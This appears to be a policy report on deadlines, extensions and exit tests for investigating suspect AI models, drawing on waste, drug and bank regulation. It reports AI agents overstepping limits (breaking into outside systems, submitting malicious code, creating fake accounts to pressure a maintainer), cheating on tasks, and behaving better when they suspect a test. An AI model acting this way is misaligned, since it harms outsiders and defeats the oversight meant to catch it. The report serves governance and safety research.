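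Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) is more critical. Six months seemed fine to Stein-Perlman for the time being, but too long once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster. Stein-Perlman also criticized the wording. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment, and to begin a new one if they had. If it checked every two months, it could check at five and a half months, find no assessment due, and not check again until seven and a half. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already required an assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought the change was meant to set a deadline for starting an evaluation instead of finishing it, because a company can't easily promise to finish work of unknown length.

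Anthropic overran the three-month interval by three days, or about 3%, and responded by doubling the interval. Three months may have been too short for good work, or the company may have relaxed the rule because it had broken it. One episode isn't enough to tell which, and this one concerned a routine test, not an inquiry into a suspect model. It does illustrate the trade-off in the invented example. If each late day had meant a day of full suspension at $10 million, Anthropic would probably have finished on time with weaker tests, and it might have been less willing to report a miss. A rule allowing one short, published extension would have covered the three days without changing the interval for every later evaluation.

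### Starting the clock

The date a deadline starts from can matter more than its length. Suppose the invented firm's commitment allows 30 days from when management formally determines that the model is suspect. The safety team begins work on day 0, but management makes its determination only on day 15. This delay moves the deadline from day 30 to day 45, and the normal inquiry finishes just in time, so the firm has no reason to pay for the larger team.

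Anthropic has written deadlines of both kinds. Its current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models it has already analysed. The company therefore controls when the 30 days begin. Its proposals for legislation would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when they discover the incident or facts that would give them a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The second wording is better when a model is under suspicion, because an outsider can work out from the logs when the facts were available.

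In OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a 30-day clock that started in late May, when staff noticed the agents' internet access, would have run out before the break-ins. Starting it in July, when engineers understood what that access meant, would have been too late to matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to record how long a model takes to build and to check, because a company being measured can influence both numbers. For the same reason, the supervisor should record when an investigation starts. Until such a supervisor exists, the first logged alert can serve as the start date.

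A new version of the model should not reset the deadline. The original suspicion should carry over unless there is evidence that its cause is gone.

### How long the clock should run

In the example, any deadline from day 28 to day 44 makes the larger team worthwhile. Even with a deadline on day 44, the normal pace costs $54 million, compared with $48 million for the larger team. A deadline on day 45 or later has no effect, so a firm that persuades outsiders it needs 50 days faces no extra pressure to finish sooner. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the firm needs that long, but records of how long earlier inquiries took would help.

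Some inquiries are too large for any reasonable deadline. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how companies lose control to their own AI agents, gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alerts from automated monitors. If staff can review about 50 alerts a week, clearing them all takes almost two years. In 30 days, staff would read about 4% of the alerts, and reading them all in that time would take about 23 times as many reviewers.

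The investigators could instead define the job so that it can end, for instance by committing in advance to read every alert above a certain severity and a random sample of the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish checking a model, which ends because the reviewers specify the work beforehand, from understanding it, which may never end. They would have the company publish what the reviewers must complete before it takes its next major step in training or release, rather than let it set the reviewers a deadline. A slow review would then hold up the company's next step, but it wouldn't restrain a suspect model that is already in use.

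The length of the deadline should depend on how much harm the model could do before it passes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues that a delay of even a couple of hours could have severe consequences, because agents work much faster than the people reviewing them. A 30-day deadline is tolerable only if the restriction already in place limits that harm. Perhaps 10 days would be reasonable for a model that has lost only its web browsing, and 90 days for one in quarantine.

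Whoever sets the expiry date of a partial restriction should also have to justify it in writing. When outside experts reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models was unable to scheme against its developers, they asked how long the argument would stay valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain a justification for that period, and that the developer state what observed behaviour would end it early. The reviewers point out that the developer is trying to build many of the abilities that would make the argument false. An expiry date needs the same kind of justification because a partial restriction rests on a similar claim, that the model is safe enough to run under these limits.

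### Extensions

Investigations run late for good reasons, such as a strange test result or a fault found to affect two models. If the commitment allowed no extensions, the firm would have to choose between a bad inquiry and a suspension that nobody thinks necessary. But a 15-day extension moves the invented firm's deadline from day 30 to day 45, and the normal pace again costs $45 million.

The incentive survives if the firm cannot count on getting the extension. With probability *p* of an extension, the normal pace costs on average

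45 × p + 180 × (1 − p)

and this falls below $48 million only when *p* is above about 98%. A firm that thinks it will probably get more time should still hire the larger team. A firm whose own chief executive grants the extension knows that it will get one. Who decides is therefore more important than how strict the written grounds are.

The more a suspension would hurt, the harder customers, investors and staff will press for more time, and the closer *p* moves to 1. A milder step that people believe will happen may be a stronger incentive to meet the deadline than a suspension they expect someone to waive.

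Companies give their own executives this sort of discretion. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab where an executive-level safety team can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. It is better to give this power to a safety team than to a product team, but both work for the company that wants to use the model. Any extension of an expiry date should require approval from someone outside the company, or that person should at least be able to refuse it.

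One extension is probably enough, because a series of them amounts to renewal. The extension can also cost the firm money. If the firm gets 15 more days but the model moves to a stricter step costing $3 million a day, working at the normal pace costs $30 million plus 15 × $3 million, or $75 million. The firm still saves money by working faster, and it avoids full suspension if it has a real difficulty.

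Publishing extensions makes repeated ones easier to notice. Anthropic already keeps a similar public record for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, with their original wording. For example, Anthropic planned to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards by 1 January 2027, and finished it on 6 October 2026. These goals are "not hard commitments", so a missed date would only cause the company some embarrassment. A log of extensions could use the same format, giving the old date, the new date, the reason and who approved it. The company could withhold a reason that would help an attacker and still publish the dates.

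### When the reviewer causes the delay

Suppose the hypothetical firm hires the larger team and submits a thorough report on day 28, but the outside reviewer needs another 10 days. Full suspension then runs from day 30 to day 38 and costs the firm $130 million, even though it did everything right. Next time, the firm will probably look for a quicker, less careful reviewer.

Delays like this are likely. In a 2024 comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a METR staff member wrote that METR could not promise thorough evaluations of all the top companies at short notice. If METR had a formal role and missed an evaluation for lack of capacity, the commenter expected it to say publicly that this was its own fault and should not count against the company. But the commenter thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity.

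A rule that pauses the deadline whenever the reviewer is late would be easy to abuse. A firm could send an incomplete file, answer questions slowly and blame the reviewer. Anthropic's proposals for legislation put this risk on the developer, who would be in violation if the evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly. That protects the quality of the review, but on its own it could also punish a developer whose reviewer had fallen ill or taken on too much work.

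The commitment could distinguish the firm's delays from the reviewer's by giving each a separate deadline. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days of receiving them, though its policy doesn't state a consequence for taking longer. For a suspect model, the firm's clock could stop when the reviewer confirms in writing that the file is complete and that access works. The existing restriction would stay unchanged during the review unless a new incident occurred. If the reviewer missed its deadline, a substitute agreed in advance would take over. If the reviewer found the file incomplete, the firm's clock would resume from where it had stopped, so the firm would gain no extra time from a careless submission.

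### Proposals for automatic consequences

Other industries have used automatic deadlines for decades, but few published proposals attach automatic consequences to a late investigation of an AI model. METR found that developers' safety frameworks commonly give timelines for evaluations. A timeline for running a test doesn't set a deadline for resolving what the test finds. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with the certification of aviation software, argues that no current AI governance document adequately states when it goes out of date. It describes the default as "implicit permanent validity" and recommends that documents name the events that would require a new check.

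Some regulatory proposals have rejected regular renewal. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for government approval of frontier models, held that certificates need not expire on a schedule because the technology moves so quickly, and relied instead on continuous monitoring and inspections. Monitoring can catch new evidence faster than an annual renewal would, but it doesn't require anyone to resolve evidence already on file.

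The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that if a company catches a model doing something plainly misaligned, such as trying to shape its successor to its own ends, the company should withdraw the model until good mitigations are ready. It also suggests naming a person with the power to withdraw the model. The proposal sets a strict trigger for withdrawal and a condition for return, but no deadline for the company to finish investigating.

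Anthropic's legislative proposals would let an agency seek to bar a developer from deploying further models until it completed a required evaluation it had missed. This would put the developer's future sales at risk, and those may be worth more than the model in question. However, the agency would have to choose to act, and under one version of the proposals it would first have to sue. The proposals would reserve restrictions on models already in use for extreme cases.

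The proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues has more of the necessary parts than the others. A safety concern would go from a named senior person to the company's board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. They also want every AI agent to have an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. This is a tightening default, but it applies to agents in general and isn't tied to an investigation. Combining the two ideas would give roughly the rule in the invented example.

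The closest match is a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), about an AI agent that writes code for a company's products. The company's claim that its oversight is adequate is valid for three months and covers only a stated model version, set of permissions and scaffold (the software that lets the model act). If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but cannot merge it into the product until the company has repeated the evaluation. Nobody has to order the restriction, and a late evaluation prolongs it, so engineers who want the agent to merge code again have a reason to finish the evaluation.

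The same example also shows a limit of any default at expiry. Suspending the agent does not affect code already in products, so a confirmed problem also triggers an audit of every shipped product that contains the agent's work. A firm that suspends a suspect model on day 30 would need a similar audit of what the model did during the first 29 days.

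## Automatic deadlines and triggers in waste, drug and bank regulation

US law has attached automatic consequences to deadlines and warning signs for decades. A 1984 law on hazardous waste set a ban to take effect if a regulator missed its deadlines, and since 1991 bank regulators have had to take stricter steps as a bank's capital falls. Drug law, by contrast, has mostly allowed renewal by default, with some medicines staying on sale while the proof that they work is overdue.

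### The hazardous waste hammer

In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. The law set no automatic consequence for missing the deadline, and EPA missed it. In *An Overview of RCRA*, a guide to the law, EPA lawyer Hill (1991) blames the Carter administration for giving the programme's funding low priority. After a citizens' lawsuit, EPA issued the rules in three parts under court order. The first came out in February 1980, almost two years late, and the last in July 1982, more than four years late. The Reagan administration then delayed further rules, and top officials became involved in a scandal over mismanagement and political favouritism.

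In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which became law on 8 November 1984, Congress gave EPA a series of tight deadlines because it no longer trusted the agency to set its own pace. Many came with a "hammer", a strict rule that would take effect automatically if EPA had not issued its own by then. The hammer was a ban for land disposal (landfills, waste ponds and similar methods) and a ready-made set of rules on tracking and disposal for small producers of waste.

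EPA could prevent the ban on a waste by setting a treatment standard, which specifies how far companies must reduce the waste's toxicity before burying it. According to EPA's history of the programme, the schedule began with the most hazardous and widespread wastes and divided the rest into thirds.

| Deadline | Wastes | Default if EPA missed it | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | Ban | Published 7 November 1986 |
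| 8 July 1987 | "California list" of acids, metals, cyanides and other wastes | Ban | Published 8 July 1987 |
| 8 August 1988 | First third of the rest | Limits on the use of landfills and ponds | Published 17 August 1988, effective 8 August |
| 8 June 1989 | Second third | Limits on the use of landfills and ponds | Published 23 June 1989, effective 8 June |
| 8 May 1990 | Final third | Ban on every listed waste still without a standard | Announced 8 May 1990 |

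EPA met all five of these deadlines, after missing its 1976 deadline by years. The U.S. Code sets the second at 32 months after the law's date, and EPA took exactly 32 months. The first four publication dates come from a federal table reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. Two of those four rules were published 9 and 15 days late but took effect on the day of the deadline. EPA announced the fifth rule on the day it was due (EPA, 1990).

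EPA's leadership and other things had also changed since 1976, so the hammer may not be the only reason EPA met its deadlines. But the 1984 law also gave EPA six months to set disposal standards for wastes it identified as hazardous after 1984, with no automatic ban if it was late. EPA adopted a broader toxicity test in March 1990, and in May 1998 it was still setting standards for some of the wastes that failed that test, more than seven years after the deadline (EPA 1998). Some of these wastes may have been harder to deal with, but EPA was punctual under the same law when a ban was coming.

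The rules that EPA issued on time were not always complete or sound. For the first two thirds of the wastes, the milder default, which lawyers called the "soft hammer", let companies keep using landfills built to the newest standards if they certified that they had no practical alternative. This allowed EPA to postpone many difficult wastes until 1990. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out part of the final rule because it let companies dilute some flammable and corrosive wastes without dealing with the toxic chemicals in them, though EPA might have made the same mistake even with more time. The deadlines also crowded out other work. Hill wrote in 1991 that the federal waste programme dealt almost exclusively with the 1984 requirements.

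### Who paid for the regulator's delay

The automatic ban would have burdened the companies that produced the waste, even though EPA controlled the timetable. A chemical plant that had done nothing wrong could have lost its only legal way to dispose of waste because EPA missed a deadline.

This probably helped, though it looks unfair. Before 1984, a company that disliked regulation gained from every month of delay. Afterwards, delay threatened its operations, so it had a reason to give EPA data and press for a rule. EPA officials would also have had to answer for any factory that shut.

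When an AI developer misses its own deadline for investigating a suspect model, the developer itself bears the consequences, which is fairer and more direct than the waste hammer. The hammer is more like a rule that makes a developer suspend its model because an outside reviewer is late. Industry could respond to the hammer by pushing EPA to hurry, but a developer that can push its reviewer to hurry can probably also push for a lenient verdict.

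The 1984 law's rules for extensions are easier to copy. EPA could postpone a ban by up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste. An individual company could get a one-year extension, renewable once, but only if it had a binding contract to build or obtain treatment capacity and could not have it ready in time for reasons beyond its control. A similar rule could require an AI developer that wants more time to show that it has already assigned the investigators and reserved the computers.

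### Drugs on sale before the proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval since 1992. It can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA "may" withdraw the approval, but the drug stays on sale until it does.

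In 2022, the federal health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that the FDA's drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and that 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials running between five and nearly twelve years late. The 35 approvals covered 18 drugs, on which the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021. The 35 were 34% of the 104, but many of the other 69 approvals were presumably too recent for their trials to be due, so the share of late trials among those that should have finished was higher.

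Trials can run late for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of patients, but a delay can also be a sign of a problem with the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually gained full approval. Drugs with low benefits or safety concerns at the start took longer to gain it, and those that showed high benefits in their trials gained it faster. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* examined 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 1992 and 2022, including some that were later withdrawn. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, longer than the median of 3.1 years to full approval.

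A stalled investigation of an AI model might deserve similar suspicion, because a developer that expects a favorable result has a strong reason to finish quickly and get the restrictions lifted.

### Makena's twelve years

The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, on 3 February 2011. In the trial behind the approval, women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to test whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one. That trial had nearly four times as many patients and found no significant effect on premature birth or on the babies' health (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*).

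The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena on 5 October 2020. The company asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the request and another fourteen to hold the hearing, partly because the two sides disputed documents and procedure. In October 2022, an advisory committee voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, and 14–1 against leaving the drug on the market during another study. The FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* dates the final decision to 6 April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal and more than twelve years after the approval.

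The deadlines in this procedure applied to the wrong party. The company had 15 days to request a hearing and 30 more to submit its evidence, which it got extended. The FDA had no comparable deadline for holding the hearing or deciding. Each month the agency delayed gave the company another month of sales, so the incentives were the reverse of those under the waste hammer. Managed Healthcare Executive (2022) reports that Medicaid spent nearly $700 million on Makena. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Reform Target?* describes a regulatory gap that also let the company keep promoting the drug.

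Covis, which had acquired Makena during the dispute, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk. It proposed to keep selling the drug only for a high-risk group while it ran another study. An AI developer whose model fails an exit test could similarly offer to limit the model to fewer customers while it does more research.

The committee's discussion of Makena gives two good reasons not to keep a product in use just because the results are inconclusive. One member, Dr Ellenberg, said that no study can prove that a drug has no effect, and that the evidence was "back to square zero". If inconclusive results are enough to keep a product in use, it may never leave the market. The committee's patient representative said that if she were offered a place in a trial while Makena was on the market, she would find a way to get the drug. Leaving a product available can therefore make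 it harder to test. This problem is milder for AI models, since investigators can run as many copies as they like, but customers who depend on a model still have a reason to oppose the inquiry. The test for lifting a restriction should specify in advance that an inconclusive result is not enough.

Fortune (2023) called Makena the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA had formally forced off the market. In 2011, the agency had withdrawn Avastin's approval for breast cancer over its maker's objections, but the drug stayed on sale for other cancers. The FDA usually avoided the formal process because it was so slow. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* describes officials privately asking or cajoling companies to withdraw their drugs.

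### The powers Congress added in 2022

Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in December 2022, which FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for companies, sets out. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. By the day of approval it must set conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish what they report. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, which replaces the old hearing with a written appeal and a meeting.

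Starting the trial before early approval may matter most. Drugs reach full approval nearly two years sooner if the trial is already running when the early approval comes, according to FDA cancer data reported by Pink Sheet, a trade publication. But companies that start early may also have more money or better drugs, so requiring an early start might not save that much time.

The faster procedure has had a promising start with Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug and the first product the FDA used it on. The agency approved the drug in February 2021 and announced its withdrawal on 23 February 2024 (Tobolowsky and Butler 2024, *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). Going from proposal to final order took seven months (Pink Sheet, *Oncopeptides' Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures*), compared with 30 for Makena. Members of the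 FDA's internal council on accelerated approvals agreed that the new process was better, particularly because it used less staff time (FDA, *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*).

But Congress did not make withdrawal automatic. The FDA still "may" withdraw a drug, and AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the expedited procedure has no time limits of its own. A company whose trial is late loses nothing until officials decide to act.

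The FDA can withdraw approval for one use of a drug and keep it for another. On 30 September 2026 it withdrew the accelerated approval of Zepzelca for certain patients with lung cancer, after a trial failed to show that the drug helped them live longer. A separate approval for maintenance treatment stayed in place (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). An AI developer could likewise set a separate test for lifting the restriction on each use of a suspect model, so that the model could not return to the company's own research because of good results in customer service.

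Late studies are also common outside accelerated approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 against the advice of some of its own experts. The agency required a further safety study of 300 patients, which was supposed to measure liver damage among other side effects. Four years later, the company had enrolled 21 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Tavneos resembles a suspect model under a partial restriction more closely than Makena does, because the evidence of danger grew while the required study made little progress.

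### Bank capital and the steps to closure

The third rule concerns a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the US, a federal fund insures deposits and pays depositors when a failed bank cannot. *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates that the crisis of the 1980s cost the insurance funds more than $125 billion.

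Bank regulators had often noticed problems but responded weakly. In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended tripwires that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. Congress created a tripwire system that year, called prompt corrective action, but tied the mandatory steps mainly to banks' capital levels.

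GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the categories. The table gives one of several capital ratios regulators use, with examples of what they must or may do.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-adjusted assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Limits on some unstable deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
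| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators can also require changes such as new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | A different test: tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The last step, closure, has a well-designed exception. A regulator can choose another action if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. The exception lapses after 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again. A commitment about a suspect model could treat extensions the same way, with the outside reviewer taking the FDIC's role.

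### A trigger that fired too late

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the system's first serious test. GAO found that 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 were open and off the regulators' lists of weak banks. Another 25 banks failed without setting off the trigger.

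The trigger caught 270 of the 295 banks that failed, or 92%, and 47% of the banks it caught failed within the period. But much of this accuracy came from acting late, because capital falls only after loans have gone bad and the bank has recorded the losses, by which time the bank may be past saving. Nearly half of the 270 failed after two quarters or less in the undercapitalised categories. Two in five were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when the process first caught them, so they had skipped the mildest compulsory step.

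All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the main purpose of the system was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for failed banks that never set off the trigger. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO found that the system might have cut losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison covers only failed banks, so it misses any that stayed healthy to avoid the trigger. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for that reason.

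A joint review by three agencies' inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that regulators had applied the rule properly, but that the sudden downturn and the rule's reliance on capital had limited its effect.

Bad loans were an earlier sign of trouble. In the third quarter of 2007, they made up 2.2% of assets at banks that would later fail and 0.8% at comparable banks. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on regulators' watch or review lists in the two years before they failed, with a median of 631 days from listing to failure. But listing a bank did not oblige anyone to act. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% received none until the last 90. Regulators could have acted sooner, because the 1991 law let them downgrade a bank for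 unsafe practices whatever its capital, and set standards for management and loan quality. GAO had previously found that they made little use of those standards.

GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that take effect earlier, such as ones based on the quality of a bank's loans. It acknowledged that a more sensitive trigger would also catch healthy banks and impose needless costs on them. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system, and only one ranked abolishing it as the best option.

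### What an AI developer can copy

The bank failures strengthen the case for a small, early automatic step. An incident that harms an outsider is like low capital, while a sandbox failure or a suspicious log entry is more like a bad loan. The OpenAI staff who noticed their agents' internet access in May 2026 were much like a bank examiner with a watch list. A developer that keeps a register of suspect models but has no compulsory first step would probably repeat the bank regulators' experience.

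The drug cases suggest starting the investigation before granting any benefit that depends on it. A developer could be required to name the investigators, give them access and begin the tests before offering a suspect model to approved customers. This would give the developer a financial reason to start the investigation, which it could easily neglect if it were already earning revenue from the model.

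The waste law supports automatic tightening, but it also shows that people can meet a deadline with incomplete work. Congress accepted that risk because it considered a flawed rule better than none. The balance is different for a suspect model, because a hasty finding that the model is safe removes the protection altogether, whereas even a hasty treatment standard made some waste less toxic. Automatic tightening for models therefore has a greater need than the waste law did for an outsider who can reject poor work.

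### Where the comparison breaks down

All three systems rely on an agency with legal power to ban a product or close a business. Under a voluntary commitment, an AI developer enforces the rules on itself, and the AI statutes described so far mostly require published frameworks and reports. Without an agency that can enforce it, an automatic consequence takes effect only if the company carries it out. Legal power is not sufficient, however, since the FDA could have withdrawn Makena much sooner than it did.

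Bank capital is also far easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Accounting rules define it, and banks report it every quarter. Even so, regulators who relied on it were misled for months at a time. AI developers have no measure as standardised. GAO could also test its indicators against hundreds of bank failures, while a developer choosing a threshold for concealment may have two or three past incidents. The developer should expect to set the first threshold badly and plan a date for revising it.

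These time limits don't transfer to AI models. The period between the first notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another and the company's disclosure of its role in the breach was 70 days, less than the 90 days regulators have to close a failing bank. Unlike a drug, which remains the same molecule throughout its trial, a model can gain new tools or a new version during an investigation, so the findings may apply to a system that nobody uses any more.

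FDIC staff told GAO that the 90-day limit gives them notice of a likely failure, so they and potential buyers can examine the bank's books, which leads to higher bids. Insured depositors also keep their money up to the legal limit, which makes a bank easier to close. Customers who lose an AI model have no such protection, and fear of stranding them gives the developer a reason to delay. Developers could partly reproduce this protection by keeping an older, better-understood model ready to take over the customers' work, which would make the promise easier to keep.

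## Outside review and the evidence needed to lift a restriction

A developer that finishes its investigation on time still has to decide whether the model can return to normal use. The exit test should specify in advance who has the burden of proof, what counts as a fix, and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

### The burden of proof

A developer can reasonably restrict a model on thin evidence, because it can easily reverse the restriction. Lifting a restriction should require stronger evidence. The developer should have the burden of proving that the model is safe, mainly because it has the model, the logs and the staff who understand them. If critics had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer could get the restriction lifted by not looking very hard for evidence of danger.

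Nobody can prove that a model is safe, so a test that demanded proof would keep every suspect model restricted forever. A realistic test would accept evidence that the suspicion was mistaken, that the developer has removed its cause, or that the model could not do serious harm under stated controls even if the suspicion were correct. In the last case, the model could return to use only under those controls.

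Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes both kinds of argument in a series of numbered claims. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that the safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be misaligned. An exit test could also use numbered claims, so that a reviewer who rejects one can work out how much of the case for lifting the restriction remains.

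### What counts as a cause found and fixed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone far beyond a cybersecurity exercise in which it was meant to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

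The test conditions were part of the cause. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice for cyber tests, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. AISI has since ended that practice and improved its sandboxing and monitoring. Under a loosely worded exit test, this would count as finding and fixing the cause.

But the internet access does not explain why the model attacked a stranger. In a separate investigation, AISI's researchers reran the exercise in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5,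 but models from other developers gave similar results.

The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records give the same reason for caution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened in tests built by one evaluation partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet after they were told that they had no access. From these cases alone, Anthropic could have blamed the misconfiguration, but Mythos 5 attacked outsiders at AISI, where the internet access was intentional.

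A stricter exit test would require the developer to reproduce the behaviour, change the suspected cause, and show that the behaviour stops, including in settings the repair did not target. The number of clean runs needed depends on how common the behaviour was. If a model misbehaves in 9 runs out of 43, there is about a 5% chance that 13 runs in a row will be clean by luck. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, the developer needs about 3,000 clean runs for the same confidence.

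These sums assume that the model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognise a test.

### Models that suspect a test

In a test by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a check on whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

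A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audit used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, those readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without both, a developer can't know how far to discount a good result.

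A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. It gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experimenter calls the work "very tentative" because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

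Some invented numbers show what this does to an exit test. Suppose that a suspect model has a 16% chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier example of a model that has set off one trigger. Safe models pass the exit test 95% of the time. Dangerous models pass 20% of the time if they don't suspect a test, and 90% of the time if they do. If no model ever suspected a test, a pass would be good news:

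P(dangerous | pass) = (0.16 × 0.2) / (0.16 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

Now suppose that dangerous models suspect a test 96% of the time. They then pass in 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.9 ≈ 87% of cases, and

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.16 × 0.87) / (0.16 × 0.87 + 0.84 × 0.95) ≈ 15%

The developer has learned almost nothing. That conclusion depends mostly on the 90% figure, which is an assumption about models that behave better when they suspect a test. A dangerous model that behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test would still usually fail.

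Models may also be most likely to suspect a test in the tests that matter most. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. The 29% and the 96% come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to get harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing what they have noticed.

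### Evidence that depends less on good behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence much more than bad ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. An exit test should adopt that rule. Otherwise a developer could count every pass and dismiss every failure by saying the model knew it was being tested.

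A developer could also run each test with and without cues that reveal it is a test, as in the Fable experiment, and publish the difference in results. A large difference would itself be a reason to keep the restriction.

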